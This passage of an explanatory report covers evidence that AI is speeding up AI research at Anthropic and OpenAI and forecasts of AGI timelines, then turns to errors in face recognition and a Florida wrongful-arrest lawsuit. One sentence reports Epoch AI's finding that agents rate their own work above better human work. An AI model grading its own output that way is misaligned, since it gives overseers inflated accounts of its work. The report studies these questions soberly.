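The result depends on how one analyses the scores. Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable choices gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR offered two explanations for the lower figure: Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'.

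METR guessed that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, but thought other factors had probably contributed in late 2025.

Outsiders cannot check the 80% figure because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." METR had kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted evidence and whether METR's findings depended on it. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets METR as hinting that the hidden case is stronger than the public one. That may be so, but METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine it.

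### A steeper line or a jump

In *dprkay's Shortform*, the blogger dprkay (2026) objected to the lines that METR drew through its data. dprkay redrew the chart in several ways and suspected that much of the apparent acceleration was a single jump when Anthropic introduced Mythos, a larger family of models.

A one-time jump in scores can look like acceleration. Suppose scores normally rise 15 points a year, and one year a much larger model adds another 10. A straight line through that year's scores would rise 25 points, about 1.7 times the usual rate. If scores then go back to rising 15 points a year, a forecast that extends the steeper line will be 10 points too high after one year and 20 after two.

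METR considered this explanation and rejected the version with only a jump at Mythos and no change in the rate of improvement. According to Mowshowitz, the scores of released models alone were consistent with that version, but the scores of the unreleased models that METR added were not. dprkay accepts this and fits a jump plus a steeper line, which rises 1.63 times as fast as before, or 1.69 times if researchers took ten weeks to start benefiting from Mythos. dprkay's best guess is that Anthropic's pace has only recently doubled, and was about 1.5 times the old pace for much of 2026.

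dprkay also lists causes that have little to do with automated research. Of the 11 Anthropic researchers whom METR quoted, two mentioned hiring, and one of them considered it the biggest factor. Another preferred an explanation that appears in the report only as a redacted "non-AI factor".

These objections weaken the claim that the pace of progress has doubled more than the claim that it has sped up at all. Greenblatt, who had studied the question closely, had expected AI to multiply the pace of progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 this year, so even dprkay's figure of 1.6 would be well above his forecast.

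### How much faster the staff would have to be

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the staff's work by much more than that. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, worked backwards from the doubling in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026).

Part of each year's progress comes from extra training compute. In a normal year, compute grows fivefold and efficiency sixfold, which together are equivalent to a 30-fold increase in compute. Doubling the pace would mean fitting two such years into one, a 900-fold gain. If compute still grew only fivefold, efficiency would have to grow 180-fold, which is 2.9 times as fast as before on a logarithmic scale. The size of that speedup is a reason to take the lower half of METR's range seriously.

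Cotra assumes that labour and experiments matter about equally in finding better methods, so the speed-up in labour must be the square of the speed-up in methods. Allowing for uncertainty, she estimates a labour speed-up of four to nine times. She then raises this to about ten, because researchers find the easy improvements first and need more and more labour to keep up the new pace. She compares this to giving every researcher ten days for each day that passes in the outside world.

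Cotra says this matches informal reports from Anthropic's staff of a speed-up of about 12 times. But people are poor judges of how much AI helps them. In May, METR (2026) criticised the sample size and framing of an earlier staff survey that Anthropic had used in a risk report, and said it is difficult to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* raises similar doubts about a survey that reported a fourfold gain, and asks what the question was and how long people spent answering it.

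A controlled trial would be better evidence, but such trials have become hard to run. In one that METR ran in early 2025, experienced programmers took 20% longer with AI tools than without them. METR started a larger trial that August with newer tools. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that the larger trial's results were unreliable because many developers refused to take part if they might have to work without AI. The people who benefit most from AI are probably the most likely to refuse, so a trial without them would underestimate the benefit. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged some developers too.

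### The companies' own figures

OpenAI's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help in October, up from 23% in March, according to the company's second *Research acceleration* report (November 2026). The success rate varied widely by type of task. In *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, Udinmwen (2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of jobs that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users.

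Because these success rates differ so much, the average can change even if the agents don't. If staff gave agents equal numbers of these two kinds of job, the success rate would be 52%. If monitoring rose to 70% of the jobs, the rate would rise to about 63%. The rate can also fall, because people tend to hand over harder work as they come to trust the agents, as the September report found.

For that September report, OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded, and estimated how long each task would have taken a person. It excluded cases with uncertain outcomes. More than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI nevertheless announced that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few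 days. The system can evidently do such work sometimes.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes the method. Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. One copy of Claude investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate copy rated how automated it was, on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. AI counts as leading a task if it does most of it from a high-level instruction while people supervise. AI at least collaborated in more than 90% of the work, but none of the work was fully autonomous.

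The rise from under 1% to 26% may exaggerate the change because the scale has steps. If Claude was just short of leading many tasks in February, a modest improvement would have moved all of them up a step at once. Claude's ratings of itself also need to be checked against human ratings, especially since Epoch AI found that agents prefer their own work to better human work.

Even if the 26% figure is accurate, it can't explain a doubling of speed. If that 26% of the work had taken 26% of the time, and AI now did it instantly without speeding up the rest, the work as a whole would go only 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). Most of the gain would have to come from the much larger share of work in which people and AI collaborate.

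### Choosing the right experiments

People still choose most of the experiments. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested whether AI could choose them. In each attempt, a model or a human expert described experiments in words, and a separate AI agent wrote the code, ran it on a single H100 chip and reported the results. The agent was the same in every attempt, and each attempt had 40 hours of chip time. The eight research problems covered subjects such as selecting training text and making models resist adversarial prompts. At least two of the 24 experts attempted each problem.

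Jaffe and Sherburn scored the models by how much chip time they needed. A model that reaches a result in 10 hours of chip time is twice as efficient as the best expert if that expert needs 20. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best experts, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. An average attempt cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert. The comparison put the model at a disadvantage by setting the average of several AI attempts against the best human attempt on each problem, but the experts were also at a disadvantage because they had to plan their experiments without AI.

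The models' efficiency has doubled every three months since December 2025, so they now reach good results much sooner. The quality of their final results has doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration.

Jaffe and Sherburn had a model classify 540 of the AI submissions by originality, and it found no component that was new to the literature. The experts' submissions had none either, so perhaps problems of this size don't require new ideas. The models were worse than the experts at judging whether a result was meaningful. The strongest experts began by measuring how much scores varied by chance, while Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment.

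The problems also came with a quick and reliable score, which real research often lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring rule for four of the problems, the efficiency of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54 times the experts' level. The drop could be due to chance, since it was measured on only four problems.

TasteVal starts from a fixed problem, so it can't test whether a model picks good problems. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) comes closer to testing this by asking models to choose the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers on 60% of the 92 pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for other human researchers and 50% expected by chance. On this evidence, AI still helps least with choosing problems, the first step of the loop.

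### Chips and slow experiments

OpenAI expects compute to become a more important limit as AI removes other bottlenecks. Its researchers ran a record number of experiments per person in August, but the company also had far more computing power than in 2025, so agents can't explain the whole increase. Agents also use computing power. The median OpenAI researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI a day in mid-August, and $2,400 a day in the November figures. At list prices, the later figure comes to about $600,000 over a year of 250 working days. OpenAI's actual cost is presumably lower, but this spending can't keep quadrupling every few months.

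However, METR found no clear bottleneck that would stop research at Anthropic from accelerating further over the next year. The finding covers only one company and one year, and Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind it. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether METR found that better planning could easily replace experiments, or that Anthropic would have enough chips for the time being.

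TasteVal gives some support to the first possibility. If a model needs less than half the chip time to reach the same result, a fixed supply of chips can produce more than twice as many such results. But each TasteVal experiment ran on one chip, while some improvements become apparent only in very large runs, and thinking faster during a three-month training run doesn't shorten it.

It would help to know whether a research group's progress keeps accelerating when it gets better AI but no extra chips. If it does, the argument that limited compute must soon slow AI research would be much weaker.

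### What the companies stand to gain

The companies have reasons both to exaggerate these figures and to play them down. OpenAI and Anthropic sell coding agents, and claims that agents do research are good advertising. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public. But a company that reports dangerous acceleration invites regulation. OpenAI published its September figures while its chief scientist was calling for mandatory safety rules and a voluntary slowdown, as Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*.

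Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold that is met if progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. In the public version of an August report, the company said AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it put its central estimate just below two and said that exceeding two was plausible, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). METR calculated an acceleration by a factor of 1.97 from one of the private figures.

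In late September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 still reported no sustained doubling due to AI, and described the model as "far from substituting" for its researchers. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Five days after METR published its review, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold for accelerated progress. It based this on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones.

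## What experts and forecasters expect

On 10 November, forecasters at the AI Futures Project predicted in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Six months earlier, a panel of experts had given a median date of 2050 for AGI, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

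The founders of DeepMind are closer to the first view. Digg reported that on 25 November Shane Legg put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50%, and provisionally estimated it at 65%. His co-founder Demis Hassabis expects AGI within two to three years, according to *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (Kanchwala, 2026). Hassabis sets a higher bar than Legg's "Minimal AGI", requiring the full range of human cognitive abilities. He has proposed an "Einstein Test", in which a system trained only on what people knew in 1911 would have to derive general relativity.

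In February, Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts, had even odds of AGI by 2033, according to *Situational awareness a two year scorecard*. The scorecard's figures need some caution, because it gives the median of a large survey of AI researchers as 2040, when the survey reported 2047. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) ran that survey in 2023 and reported it in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Their research project repeated it in 2024, and the headline of AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* describes the new answers as "sooner than we thought". Todd (2026) reports one of those answers, on mathematics, in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*.

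| Who | When | What they predict | Probability or date | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | Nov 2026 | AI that can replace the best human AI researchers | Likely in 2027 | Extrapolation and a computer model |
| AI Futures Project | Nov 2026 | AI that can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 | The same |
| Shane Legg | Nov 2026 | "Minimal AGI" | Over 50% before 2028 | Personal judgment |
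| Demis Hassabis | 2026 | AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities | Within two to three years | Personal judgment |
| Expert panel | Apr–May 2026 | AGI that beats top professionals at desk work, cheaply | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2050 | Survey |
| Superforecasters on the same panel | Apr–May 2026 | The same | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2047 | Survey |
| Metaculus users | Feb 2026 | AGI | 25% by 2029, 50% by 2033 | Combined forecasts of about 2,000 people |
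| 1,580 AI researchers | Dec 2024 | AI solves an open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize Problem | Median about 2054 | Survey |
| 2,778 AI researchers | 2023 | Machines outperform people at every task | 10% by 2027, 50% by 2047 | Survey |
| The same researchers | 2023 | Every occupation becomes fully automatable | 10% by 2037, 50% by 2116 | Survey |

### How the AI Futures Project reached 2027

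The group considers a company to have a superhuman AI researcher if it would rather fire all its human researchers and keep the AI than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. As recently as August, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher and the group's most bullish member, saw only a 50% chance of this happening before 2029.

METR's report on Anthropic changed the group's forecast more than anything else. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口：超级AI研究员可能明年就来* (2026), Anthropic's models had been gaining about 15 points a year on its capability index and were now gaining about 29, or 1.9 times as many. METR guessed that AI accounts for 80% of the increase, which would mean that AI by itself makes progress about 1.7 times as fast (1 + 0.8 × 0.9). The group calculated that this was five months ahead of *AI 2027*, its own scenario of very rapid progress.

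Lifland and colleagues then estimated the date in six ways.

| Method | What it assumes | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Research taste (skill at choosing experiments) | It keeps improving at the recent pace | July or September 2027 |
| Labour speed-up | Staff's own estimates of how much AI helps them keep growing exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Automation levels | AI keeps taking over Anthropic's research tasks at the recent rate | Late 2027 |
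| Speed-up per point of capability | Each further point on the index adds more speed than the last | July or December 2027 |
| Tom Davidson's toy model | Better AI software builds still better software without needing more chips | Some time in 2027 |
| Filtered model | The group's full model, restricted to runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

The first three methods are cautious in that they leave out any further speed-up from automation. The second may still be too optimistic, because people are poor judges of how much AI helps them.

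The filtered model needs more explanation. The group had already built a computer model of AI progress, with many uncertain quantities in it. The method goes roughly like this:

1. Pick a plausible value for each uncertain quantity and run the model forward, which produces one possible future.
2. Do this many times.
3. Throw away every future in which AI isn't making progress about 1.7 times as fast in November 2026.
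4. Find the median date for a superhuman researcher in the futures that are left.

Keeping only the futures that also had a speed-up of just 1.2 in May moves the date later, because the speed-up in the model typically takes less than six months to grow from 1.2 to 1.7.

Filtering discards nearly all of the model's futures. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model gave less than a 4% chance to a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November. A measurement that surprising means that either the model or the measurement was badly wrong. Filtering relies on the measurement being right and on the model's few extreme futures being extreme for the right reasons. Lifland and colleagues looked for the model's mistake but couldn't reach strong conclusions about what it was.

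METR's range for the total speed-up was 1.3 to 3. With the same 80% share, the speed-up due to AI would be about 1.24 at the low end and 2.6 at the high end. Ryan Greenblatt's expected range for this year includes 1.24, so a speed-up of that size would give forecasters little reason to change their forecasts. The agreement between the six methods is also weaker evidence than it seems, because several of them rely on METR's estimate or on Anthropic's figures.

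Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees that the dates should be earlier but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He worries that some people are overreacting to one report and thinks much of their update should have come months ago. That seems about right, given how much the forecast depends on a single company.

### Why the dates are so far apart

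Part of the gap between 2027 and 2050 comes from differing definitions. The AI Futures Project's 2027 date is for a system that does one job. The expert panel's definition of AGI requires a system to outperform the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mostly non-physical occupation. The system must also be on sale and cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the panel, asked when more than half the panel would agree that such a system exists.

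The date of 2050 also applies only if this happens before 2100, which the median expert thought 80% likely. The experts' median conditional forecast was a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Multiplying by 80% gives an overall chance of roughly 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the panel's overall odds reach 50% only in the late 2050s. (This is rough, because it multiplies medians from different questions.)

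The AI Futures Project and the panel define their milestones differently, but their forecasts differ mostly because they disagree about how AI will develop. In its second forecast, the AI Futures Project gives a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. The panel gives AGI only about a 20% chance by 2039, although its bar is arguably lower. Waiting for the price to fall and for panellists to agree might take a few years, but it seems very unlikely to take more than a decade.

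Some forecasters don't define AGI. The investor Nathan Benaich ends the list of nine predictions in his *State of AI Report 2026* with "AGI 2027" without saying what would count as AGI, an omission Lee (2026) criticizes in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*. This is unfortunate because Benaich is one of the few people who grade their own forecasts every year. Of last year's ten, he counted two as correct, five as partly correct and three as wrong.

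The wording of a question can matter even more than the definition. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that the researchers gave a 50% chance of machines outperforming people at every task by 2047, but a 50% chance of all occupations being fully automatable only by 2116. An occupation is a collection of tasks, so a machine that can do every task can do every occupation, and the second date should be no later than the first. Instead, it is 69 years later. Perhaps people asked about "tasks" think of tests and programs, while people asked about "occupations" think of nurses and judges. Neither date can be a considered view that the researchers would give regardless of how the question was worded.

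Each researcher surveyed gave a few pairs of years and probabilities, so the analysts had to fit a curve to each person's answers and then combine the curves. Adamczewski points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (2024) that both steps involve judgment. Suppose three people are certain that AGI will arrive in 2030, 2040 and 2100 respectively. Averaging their dates gives 2057, but averaging their probabilities gives a two-thirds chance of AGI by 2040.

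Forecasts also depend on who answers. In one survey about AI progress in 2025, half the respondents expected AI to surpass people at every cognitive task by 2030, which is 17 years earlier than the median forecast of the 2,778 researchers. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes these respondents, with some simplification, as junior AI professionals of a kind common in the AI safety community. Their question left out physical work and they answered it later, but these differences probably don't account for the whole gap.

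Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* and found a similar split, with academics more sceptical of explosive growth than staff at the leading companies were. The expert panel has a different makeup. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025), only 63 of the 277 experts in an earlier round were computer scientists, and the others were economists, industry professionals and staff at policy institutes.

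Forecasts go out of date quickly. Researchers' median forecast for when machines will outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. ChatGPT was released in that interval. When the expert panel's last survey opened on 20 April 2026, the longest time horizon at 80% success was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours.

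The panel hadn't seen Astra, the autumn's mathematical proofs or METR's report on Anthropic when it gave its date of 2050. Someone should ask the same people again, though their answers may not change much. Between mid-2025 and spring 2026, 74% of the participants who answered both times stayed within one level of their earlier forecast on a ten-level scale of AI's social impact.

In a March 2025 survey by AAAI, a scientific association for AI, 76% of 475 researchers thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to achieve AGI (Voss, 2026, *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034*). The question was about a method, though people still cite the result as a forecast of when AGI will arrive. A researcher could give that answer and still expect someone to find a better method by 2030. Reasoning models were only six months old at the time, and it isn't obvious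 whether they counted as a current approach.

### Too fast, then too slow

Early AI forecasts were far too optimistic. In 1965 the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Five years later, Marvin Minsky predicted a machine that could grease a car. Both predictions now look absurd, and sceptics reasonably cite them when someone promises AGI in two years.

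Public figures have continued to make such mistakes. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) found that four of the five predictions it had settled by September were wrong. Geoffrey Hinton had predicted that AI would make radiologists obsolete by 2021, and Elon Musk that it would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. OpenAI's Sam Altman had wrongly expected agents to join the workforce in 2025, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei had wrongly expected AI to be writing 90% of code that year. The correct prediction was that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. However, the ledger collects "the loudest public predictions", which are probably wrong more often than quieter ones.

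Since early 2025, most forecasters have instead underestimated AI progress. Todd, who had argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, reviewed his own and others' forecasts. He had expected AI to reach 32% on the FrontierMath benchmark by the end of 2026. It reached 40% a year early and 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, were among those who underestimated progress most. They expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annual revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it was already $100 billion in July. Todd found that the company leaders were slightly too optimistic. When they said something would happen in six months, it usually took six to 18 months.

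The forecasts were furthest off in mathematics. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. A quarter of the experts put the chance at 30% or less, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). Todd counts OpenAI's September 2026 proof about the Navier–Stokes equations as a solution to one of these problems. A proof of another, the Riemann hypothesis, followed in November. Todd had given this sort of result a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

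Most forecasters, Todd included, underestimated how well AI would do on tests and how much people would pay for it, but they were right that it would have no large effect on GDP or employment by now. This matters for any definition of AGI that requires a system to do people's jobs, because forecasters who underestimated progress on FrontierMath may not be underestimating how soon AI could do an accountant's job.

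### Two corrections

On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra predicted that the longest 50% time horizon would be about 24 hours at the end of the year. She gave 15 hours as her 20th percentile and 40 as her 80th. METR's 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 in February persuaded her that her forecast was too low. On 5 March, in *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, she guessed that the true year-end figure would be over 100 hours, if anyone could measure it.

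METR's figure in November was 27 hours. So far, the forecast that Cotra abandoned after seven weeks is much closer to that figure than the one that replaced it. The comparison isn't quite fair to her, because METR had switched to new, harder tasks, and she had said that measuring such long horizons might prove impossible. But she based her revised forecast on very few tasks. METR's set had only 19 software tasks longer than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time.

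The AI Futures Project has changed its dates more often, and in both directions. In mid-2024, Kokotajlo's median date for an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, was 2027. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, his median had moved to 2028 by the time *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) came out, and several co-authors had later dates. The team kept 2027 in the title because they thought it the most likely single year, but many readers wrongly took this to mean that they thought the explosion would probably happen by then.

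In December, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had, largely because the group now expected less help from AI before that point. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress on measurable quantities was at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that rate, the events that the scenario placed in 2027 would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. The pair later raised their estimate to about 75%.

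Forecasts came forward again in April, when Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that Kokotajlo's median for automated coding had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. This was partly because of new data from METR. Opus 4.6 had also impressed him, so he lowered the 80% time horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one. At his estimate of four months per doubling, that change alone brings his forecast forward by about six months. In October, a month before the group settled on 2027 for its AI researcher, Voss was still reporting his January date of 2034 for AGI.

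The group deserves credit for publishing its reasons each time, and for lengthening its dates even though that made its famous scenario look wrong. Frequent changes aren't a fault in themselves, since new evidence should change a forecast, but a date that moves back by several years and then forward again within twelve months must have an error of at least a few years. Cotra's experience is also a reason for caution about November's update, which likewise followed one surprising and noisy measurement.

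### Who gains from which date

Company leaders raise money by promising rapid progress. In January 2025, Amodei said that by 2026 or 2027 AI would be broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things, according to Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees*. The expert panel's forecasts were far more conservative. But company leaders also see models that outsiders haven't seen, and by Todd's scoring they have been less wrong than the disinterested superforecasters. Their incentives are a reason to ask for evidence and perhaps to add a year to their timelines.

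The AI Futures Project wants an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, and a forecast of 2027 makes that much more urgent. Sceptics also have interests at stake. Yann LeCun runs a company that depends on language models being a dead end, and a professor who has spent twenty years on another method has an interest in that method being necessary.

Selection effects are harder to see than incentives. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* warns that surveys of AI researchers may include too many optimists, who are more likely to enter the field. Within the field, selection can leave professors more sceptical as a group, because a professor who becomes convinced that AGI is two years away has a strong reason to join a company that is building it. This could produce the split that Field and colleagues found even if working at a company changed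 nobody's mind.

### What opinion adds

Most of these forecasters look at the same few measurements. If ten of them move their dates earlier after reading METR's report on Anthropic, the report and the ten forecasts should still be counted as one piece of evidence. We also can't use experts' track records on predicting AGI to judge whom to trust, because it has never happened.

An expert's opinion is more informative when the expert knows something that outsiders don't. METR's staff saw the evidence that Anthropic redacted, so their guess of 80% reflects information that readers can't get from the published charts. Legg and Hassabis's opinions also reflect inside information, although they haven't said how much of their confidence comes from unreleased models.

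Forecasts also depend on expert judgment where measurements are missing. METR can report that a model has a 27-hour time horizon, but no measurement shows what horizon an automated engineer would need. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, call this a huge weakness of their original method and say it is unclear whether any finite horizon would be enough. Forecasters still have to choose a number, and requiring a horizon of three years instead of one can change the forecast date as much as several months of new data.

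## How errors by narrow recognition systems cause harm

A system far from general intelligence can still cause an innocent person to be jailed. The harm from its mistakes depends on what the system is connected to, how many people it affects and whether anyone checks its output. A face matcher's wrong name in a photo album mislabels a holiday picture, but the same mistake in a police file can lead to an arrest. An error that happens once in a million comparisons will happen often if the system makes billions of them. A wrong answer does little damage if someone checks it against other evidence before acting.

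None of these conditions requires the system to reason, plan or learn. Better accuracy reduces mistakes, but it can also lead people to connect a system to more things and check it less.

### How a computer recognises a face

A face matcher first finds the face in a photograph, and may resize it or adjust the brightness. It then uses a neural network to turn the face into a list of numbers called a template. Developers train the network to produce similar templates from two photographs of the same person, even if the lighting or hairstyle has changed. To compare two templates, the software calculates a similarity score and checks it against the threshold.

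The system's owner chooses the threshold "to implement a policy", according to slides by Grother, who works on face recognition at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Raising the threshold reduces false matches, in which the system treats two different people as the same person, but also makes the system miss more true matches.

The meaning of a similarity score depends on the algorithm, so the score can't be read as a probability. Grother's slides give the scores of several algorithms for two photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart. A 2025 algorithm from the company Paravision scored the pair at 0.41, which is a strong match because two different people would score that high less than once in two million comparisons. A 2014 algorithm from NEC gave the pair a higher score, 0.56, but this counts as a failure because different people would reach that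 score about once in 500 comparisons.

An airport gate compares a traveller's face only with the photograph in the passport, and a false match lets an impostor through. A police search compares one photograph with every face in a database, and a false match points to someone who may have nothing to do with the crime.

Searches also differ in how they use the threshold. A search for identification returns only faces that score above it, and may return nobody. For investigations, NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2020) sets the threshold at zero, so the search always returns a list of the most similar faces, even if the culprit isn't in the database.

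### NIST's tests

NIST tests any algorithm that a developer submits, and by 2026 it had tested more than 350 for one-to-one comparison. A new entry from Iris ID ranked a little above the middle, according to Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1*. Its best result was 112th place, on photographs taken at border crossings. It missed 1.08% of true matches when the threshold allowed one false match per million comparisons.

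The best algorithms also do well at searching databases. ID Tech's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024) reported that NEC's algorithm missed only 0.15% of the people it should have found. Even in 2018, NIST found that the most accurate algorithm missed fewer than 0.2% of people in a database of 12 million when the photographs were good portraits. But for at least 10% of images, true matches scored no better than false ones because the person had aged or the image was poor, so a human had to decide.

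In 2019 NIST published a large study of how facial recognition error rates differ between groups. One algorithm falsely matched 0.1% of pairs of Black women, ten times its rate for white men, and 0.025% of pairs of Black men. The Security Industry Association's *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics* replies that all these rates are 0.1% or lower, and that weak algorithms rarely reach the market. The first point is reasonable for a phone lock but not for a search. Searching for one face among a million people of the same group would give 1,000 false matches at a rate of 0.1% and 100 at 0.01%. Police would use a stricter threshold for a search that size, but the tenfold difference might remain.

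The 2019 study also tested searches of 1.6 million mugshots. Some algorithms produced many more false matches for some groups than for others, but NIST (2019) stressed that not all did, and that the fairest were also among the most accurate. Those exact figures are now out of date, but NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, with a table last updated in March 2025, shows how one-to-one error rates vary by age, sex and race. A police force therefore needs the figures for its own algorithm at its own threshold, since an industry average could greatly understate or overstate that algorithm's errors.

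### Rare targets and large databases

Suppose police scan 100,000 passers-by, of whom 10 are wanted. The system detects 90% of wanted people and raises a false alert for one in every 1,000 others. It will find 9 of the 10, but it will also raise about 100 false alerts, so only about 8% of its alerts are correct. In general,

share of alerts that are correct = b × d / (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

where b is the base rate (the share of people scanned who really are wanted), d is the detection rate and f is the false alert rate. With the same system, the result changes enormously with the base rate.

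| Wanted people among 100,000 | True alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | about 100 | 8% |
| 100 | 90 | about 100 | 47% |
| 1,000 | 900 | about 99 | 90% |

The false alert rate also depends on the length of the watchlist, because the system compares each passer-by with everyone on it. If one comparison in 10 million produces a false match and the list has 10,000 faces, about one innocent passer-by in 1,000 will trigger an alert.

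Searching a database of 10 million faces with a false-match rate of one in a million gives about 10 false matches. If the search also finds the culprit, he is one of about 11 candidates. If he isn't in the database, all the candidates are innocent. Florida's FACES database held more than 38.5 million images in 2022, so a search with the same error rate would give about 38 false matches, though some could be images of the same person.

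The search picks these innocent people out of millions because they look like the culprit, so an officer who glances at a false match will usually see a strong resemblance.

### Why accuracy falls outside the laboratory

Face recognition software makes a less reliable template from a blurred or shadowed face because the image shows less detail. In passport photographs and mugshots, people face the camera in good light with a neutral expression. A shop's security camera may be mounted near the ceiling and catch a customer half turned away under a cap.

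NIST also calculates its miss rate only from searches for people whose photographs it has put in the database. It counts how often the right person fails to appear with a high enough score. This is a sensible way to compare algorithms, but a detective doesn't know whether the thief has ever had a mugshot taken. If the thief isn't in the database, a low miss rate doesn't protect the innocent people whom the search lists as possible matches.

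Police can also degrade a picture before they search. In one Florida case, an officer apparently used his phone to photograph a computer screen showing the security footage, and colleagues then ran that photograph through face recognition.

### A crabber from Fort Myers

That search led to the arrest of Robert Dillon, a commercial crabber. He is suing with the help of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), and ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026) gives his side of the story, which a court has yet to test:

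1. In November 2023 a man at a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach tried to persuade a girl under twelve to leave with him. The manager said he was a regular customer.
2. The investigator sent pictures of the man to nearby forces. A sergeant at the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office ran them through face recognition and reported "a 93% match on facial features" to Dillon, who lived more than 300 miles away.
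3. The investigator phoned Dillon. Dillon said he had never been to Jacksonville Beach, and that he had a scar running from his hairline to his nose. The investigator said he was convinced it was him.
4. In January an officer showed the manager six photographs, including Dillon's. She wrote that she was 100% sure he was the man.
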